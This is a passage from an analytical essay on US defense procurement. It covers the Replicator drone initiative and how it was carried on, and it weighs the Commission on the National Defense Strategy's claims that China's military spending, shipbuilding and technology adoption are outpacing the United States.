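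The two accounts differ most over secrecy. Hicks told few people in advance, to stop opponents from delaying or weakening the plan. Haley and colleagues accept that this reduced early resistance, but argue it also made the services late in planning crews, training and supplies. Hicks seems to have partly come to agree. For Replicator 2, a follow-up on defenses against small drones that Austin announced in September 2024, Hicks and Grady involved the services in choosing the problem, and Hicks phoned each service secretary before the launch.

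They also disagree about money. The students want a permanent fund at DIU. Hicks wanted Replicator to make it easier for the services to invest on their own, and she required most of the second group of systems to come with funding from whoever proposed them. Her approach is closer to the Commission's idea of an end user who owns the project, since a service that pays for a drone has a reason to keep it. A permanent fund would protect new projects from late budgets, but it could also let the services keep expecting someone else to pay for drones.

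### What came after

Money for drones grew quickly. In July 2025 Congress passed a budget law that included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems and raised DIU's flexible funding from $1 billion to $2 billion. Hicks and Sherman quote an analysis that found at least $7.7 billion in the law for cheap precision weapons and drones of the kind Replicator bought. They estimate that $4 billion to $8 billion went to expanding the types of system in Replicator's first phase. In November 2025 the Army said it aimed to buy at least a million drones within two to three years.

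The Pentagon and Congress have gone well beyond Replicator in funding, and the Army plans to buy for itself, which is what the Commission most wanted a service to do. But the July money came in a one-time law outside the annual budget, and the million drones are still only a target. Replicator's record is a good reason to wait for deliveries before calling either effort a success.

The Pentagon also split up the initiative. In August 2025 Hegseth moved Replicator 2 into a new task force, JIATF 401, which reports to the deputy secretary and announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026. The original drone effort went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division of Special Operations Command. Hicks and Sherman cite press reporting that delays were one reason for the move. They are reassured by Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific and said in December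 2025 that the effort was "very much alive" and that troops were exercising with it. His statement is useful evidence because his command was the main customer, but we can't tell from it how many drones the command has.

DIU's director, Beck, resigned in the same month as the deadline, and technology chief Emil Michael became acting director, as Haley and colleagues note. Hegseth later gave Michael authority over the innovation offices, a partial step toward the coordination the Commission asked for.

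It gives less support to the Commission's hope that rapid buying would stop depending on senior leaders. One successor to Replicator answers directly to the deputy secretary. The other belongs to Special Operations Command, which the Commission had already listed among the parts of the military that buy faster than the services. The Army's drone purchases will be a better test, because they have to go through a service the commissioners thought was too slow.

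## China's military growth as the measure of speed

A 23-month wait for drone software is too slow only if a war starts first or an opponent fields something better in the meantime. The Commission on the National Defense Strategy used China to argue that both could happen. It agreed with the Pentagon that China is the "pacing challenge" and added that China is in many ways "outpacing" the United States. It wrote that China's two decades of focused investment had "largely negated" the US military advantage in the Western Pacific. The commissioners were "not confident" that US forces would win a regional war against China.

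Edelman told the Senate Armed Services Committee that US forces start to lose their dominance within about a thousand miles of China's shore. He added that the US still has the world's strongest military, with the longest reach. His point about lost dominance therefore applies to one region, where China can concentrate its forces and the US has to bring many of its own across an ocean.

China could be outpacing the US by spending more, building more, or adopting new technology sooner. The commissioners used all three comparisons without distinguishing them, and they gave much better evidence that China is building more than that it is adopting technology sooner.

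### The 2027 deadline

China's leader, Xi Jinping, set the deadline. Admiral John Aquilino, who then commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, testified in March 2024 that all indications pointed to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), being ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, as Xi had ordered. The Commission concluded that the US would have to fight largely with the forces it already had or could bring in quickly.

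The budget calendar left little time. By July 2024 the Pentagon had already sent Congress its fiscal 2025 request, so only the next two requests could bring new money before 2027. With an average delay in Congress, the second would not take effect until the end of January 2027. The drone software would not reach the Army until early 2029.

Xi instructed the PLA to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, but William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that this did not mean Xi had decided to attack in 2027. The commissioners also wrote that war was not inevitable, and that they could not tell whether China's economic and demographic problems made it more or less likely. In December 2025 the Pentagon's annual report on China's military still said the PLA expected to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

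A 2027 deadline supports only part of the Commission's technology agenda. It is a good reason to buy finished products and more missiles and to protect air bases, but a weaker reason to rebuild the whole buying system, because most of the benefits would arrive later. The commissioners therefore asked for better use of existing forces immediately and new capabilities to keep deterring China after that.

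### How much China spends

The Commission estimated China's annual defense spending at "as much as $711 billion", the defense analyst Mackenzie Eaglen's figure for the buying power of China's 2022 budget. In support, it cited Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor, who put the true budget at about $700 billion, three times what Beijing publishes.

The $711 billion estimate of Chinese military spending is about 84 percent of the $850 billion US defense budget that the commissioners cited. By Paparo's account, Beijing admits to roughly a third of what it spends, which would be $237 billion, or about 28 percent of the US budget. China therefore appears to spend either nearly as much as the United States or far less, depending on the estimate. Both percentages would be somewhat higher if measured against the US budget for 2022, which was smaller than the one for 2024.

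The 7.2 percent increase that China announced in March 2024 applies only to its official defense budget. That is about $17 billion on a budget of $237 billion. If China's estimated total defense spending of $711 billion grew at the same rate, the increase would be $51 billion, but outsiders don't know whether the unpublished part grew that fast.

The commissioners acknowledged in a footnote that other estimates are lower. They cited *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024), in which Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham conclude that China spends well under half as much as the US on a comparable basis.

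Estimates diverge this much partly because analysts have to decide whether to count spending that China's official budget leaves out, such as the coast guard, paramilitary police and military research. If they add these items for China, they should also add comparable US spending outside the Pentagon's budget, including nuclear warheads and veterans' benefits, which makes the US total much larger.

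Analysts also have to estimate how much China's money buys. As an invented example, suppose China spends the equivalent of $100 at market exchange rates, with $40 going to pay and $60 to equipment. If Chinese wages are half the US level, the $40 buys as much labor as $80 would in the US. If equipment is a fifth cheaper, the $60 buys as much as $75 would, for a total of $155. An analyst who applied the wage discount to the whole budget would get $200, which is too high because advanced engines and chips are not half price in China. Two careful analysts could therefore differ by a quarter or more even if they agreed about hidden spending.

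The Commission did not explain the method behind the $711 billion or say why it preferred that figure. Paparo's support adds a little credibility because he has access to intelligence, but he also commands the forces that would benefit most from a larger US budget. The lower estimate seems the safer basis for comparing total effort. But it doesn't establish the regional balance, because the US also pays for forces in Europe and the Middle East.

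Neither figure measures how quickly a military adopts new technology, because much of any defense budget goes to pay, fuel and maintenance, and a country can spend a lot on old designs.

### How much China builds

Edelman told the House Armed Services Committee that "outpacing" was based on "production rates and other indicia", according to the hearing transcript. The Commission's case is strongest on these measures. China has the world's largest navy, with more than 370 ships and submarines. The US Navy has 287 and has had fewer than 300 crewed ships every year since 2003. It wants 381, but the Commission wrote that US shipyards could not deliver that many until at least 2042, even with much more investment.

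The commissioners also repeated the US Navy secretary's statement that one Chinese shipyard has more capacity than all American shipyards combined. David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, warned in 2020 that the US would lose a production race in a long war, the reverse of its position in the Second World War.

Ship counts are an incomplete measure of naval strength because a small patrol ship counts the same as an aircraft carrier. The commissioners still credited the US with an undersea advantage. But China's lead in shipbuilding capacity is so large that differences in quality probably don't offset it, especially if both sides have to replace losses.

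The US supply of missiles is a more immediate problem. In public war games of a conflict with China, the US largely ran out of munitions in as little as three to four weeks, and it ran out of some important types, such as anti-ship missiles, within days. The commissioners wrote that replacing them would take years.

Producing military equipment in large numbers is different from adopting new technology quickly. China could launch dozens of warships built to a ten-year-old design, and the US could put excellent new software into a shrinking fleet. The two are related, because a military that wants tens of thousands of new drones needs factories to make them, but more shipyards would not help the Army unit waiting for its navigation software.

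### How fast China adopts technology

The Commission gave very little evidence on adoption. It gave no figures for China's "accelerating speed", such as how long the PLA takes to develop a weapon or how much AI it uses. It also wrote that China's modernization "cannot be fully described in unclassified terms". Classified intelligence may well support the claim, but the public can't check it.

A fair test would compare similar products, such as Chinese and American drones that can navigate through jamming. It would record when each military first asked for one, when the first unit received it, how many units had it a year later, and whether it worked. The choice of starting point would still matter, because a country that copies a foreign design skips some of the research and will look faster without necessarily having a better buying system.

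Officials have made bolder comparisons than the Commission did. In 2022 Cameron Holt, an Air Force general responsible for contracting, said China was getting new weapons five to six times faster than the US. People often repeat this figure, but it comes from a speech, and it is unclear which weapons Holt meant.

Purchasing records are better evidence on AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025) examined thousands of AI-related PLA contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense firms and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many smaller private companies and universities also won contracts. That suggests the PLA has had some success in buying from outside the traditional defense industry, the problem that worries the Commission most. But the mix of suppliers, like the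 venture-backed share of Pentagon contracts, is little evidence of speed.

The PLA also faces many obstacles to adopting AI. In a 2024 study for the same center, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick reviewed articles by Chinese defense experts and found that the experts worried about poor data, weak networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI systems. Some of these problems resemble those US auditors found at the Pentagon. Since 2022, US export controls have also made it harder for Chinese organizations to get the most advanced AI chips.

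Corruption may slow the PLA too. China's Communist Party expelled two former defense ministers for corruption in 2024. In October 2025 it expelled He Weidong, one of the military's most senior generals, and in January 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating Zhang Youxia, who ranked directly below Xi in the military command. Purges on this scale could make officers reluctant to try new suppliers, much as fear of cost overruns does in the Pentagon. They could also remove officials who took bribes to buy bad equipment, so the long-term effect is unclear.

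The PLA plausibly adopts some technologies faster than the US does, especially drones and other products that China already makes in bulk. Public evidence does not show that it is faster in general or with AI.

The finding can hold without that comparison. If a war could start in 2027, equipment that arrives in 2029 is late however long the PLA takes to buy its own. But the Commission would then be relying on the deadline, and on the judgment that US forces need the new equipment to deter China, rather than on the claim that the US is moving more slowly than China.

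### Ukraine and the Houthis

The commissioners had better evidence of fast adoption from two much smaller forces. In Ukraine they saw innovation "at a speed largely foreign to the U.S. government". Harman told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written answers that companies in Ukraine had bought drones, parts and 3D-printing systems online and modified them as needed. She argued that commercial technology is "good enough" when systems are cheap, the military needs a lot of them, and little is lost if one fails.

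Edelman cautioned that Russian electronic warfare had undone some of Ukraine's gains from off-the-shelf drones, so a quick first purchase is not enough without the fast reprogramming he called for in the House.

Houthi attacks show how expensive it can be to defend against cheap weapons. Senator Angus King complained that the US was shooting down $20,000 Houthi missiles with missiles that cost $4.3 million. Representative Adam Smith gave the House Armed Services Committee a similar example of a $2 million missile used against a $10,000 drone. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the expensive missile may save a ship worth far more than either weapon. But an attacker who can keep sending cheap drones will eventually exhaust the defender's stock.

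King thought lasers were an obvious answer and said the Pentagon had halved its budget for directed energy in three years. Edelman agreed that the US should invest more, but said earlier laser programs had been oversold. He pointed to British and Israeli systems as signs of progress.

Ukraine and the Houthis show that a force with little money can adapt commercial technology quickly in combat. China has no comparable record, because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. But Ukraine is fighting for its survival, and the Houthis had Iran's backing. Neither runs a large peacetime bureaucracy, so they are a poor guide to how fast the Pentagon could move or how fast the PLA does. China may still learn from the war in Ukraine without fighting there. Harman noted reports that Russia was sharing battlefield lessons with its partners.

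### Whether the Commission overstates the threat

The low estimates of Chinese spending are one reason to suspect exaggeration. Another is the members' ties to defense companies, which critics had raised before the Commission began work. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about these ties in written questions after the Senate hearing. Harman and Edelman replied that they were retired from government, had no full-time employer, and had complied with the ethics rules. They wrote that neither of them was a fiduciary (such as a director) of any organization with a financial interest in the Commission's work. Their reply covers their own positions in 2024, but not those of the other six members.

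Few legislators at the hearings disputed the threat. Smith called the threats probably the most complicated in US history, but said it was "simply impossible" for the US to spend enough to meet them all on its own. He listed expensive failures, including an $8 billion amphibious vehicle for beach landings that modern missiles had made unrealistic. Senator Eric Schmitt wanted European allies to pay more so that the US could concentrate on China.

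Harman and Edelman agreed that allies should do more, but rejected choosing between regions. They argued that a war with China would probably spread because Russia or another rival would help China or exploit the distraction. Edelman recalled that critics had once told him there was no evidence of Russia and China working together on nuclear forces. Days before the hearing, the two countries had flown strategic bombers together near Alaska. The flight is good evidence of growing cooperation, but it does not show that they would fight a war together.

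The Commission's warning about several simultaneous wars mainly supports a bigger military. The argument for faster adoption depends on much weaker assumptions about the threat. Someone who thinks an invasion of Taiwan is unlikely, and that China spends half of what the Commission suggested, could still object to a two-year wait for cheap software.

### The 2026 strategy

In January 2026, the Trump administration replaced the strategy that the Commission had reviewed. The new National Defense Strategy puts defending the US homeland first and deterring China second, "through strength, not confrontation". It expects allies to take on much more of their own defense.

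Harman and Edelman pointed out in their answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the 2022 strategy also listed the homeland first, but tied that priority to the threat from China. The new order of priorities is closer to what Schmitt wanted than to the Commission's plan for forces in three regions at once. Harman had told senators that the word "pivot" should probably be retired, because the US could not safely leave any region.

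The change may matter less for technology, because the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new AI models follows the pace of commercial AI companies. The rule would apply even if the PLA made no progress.
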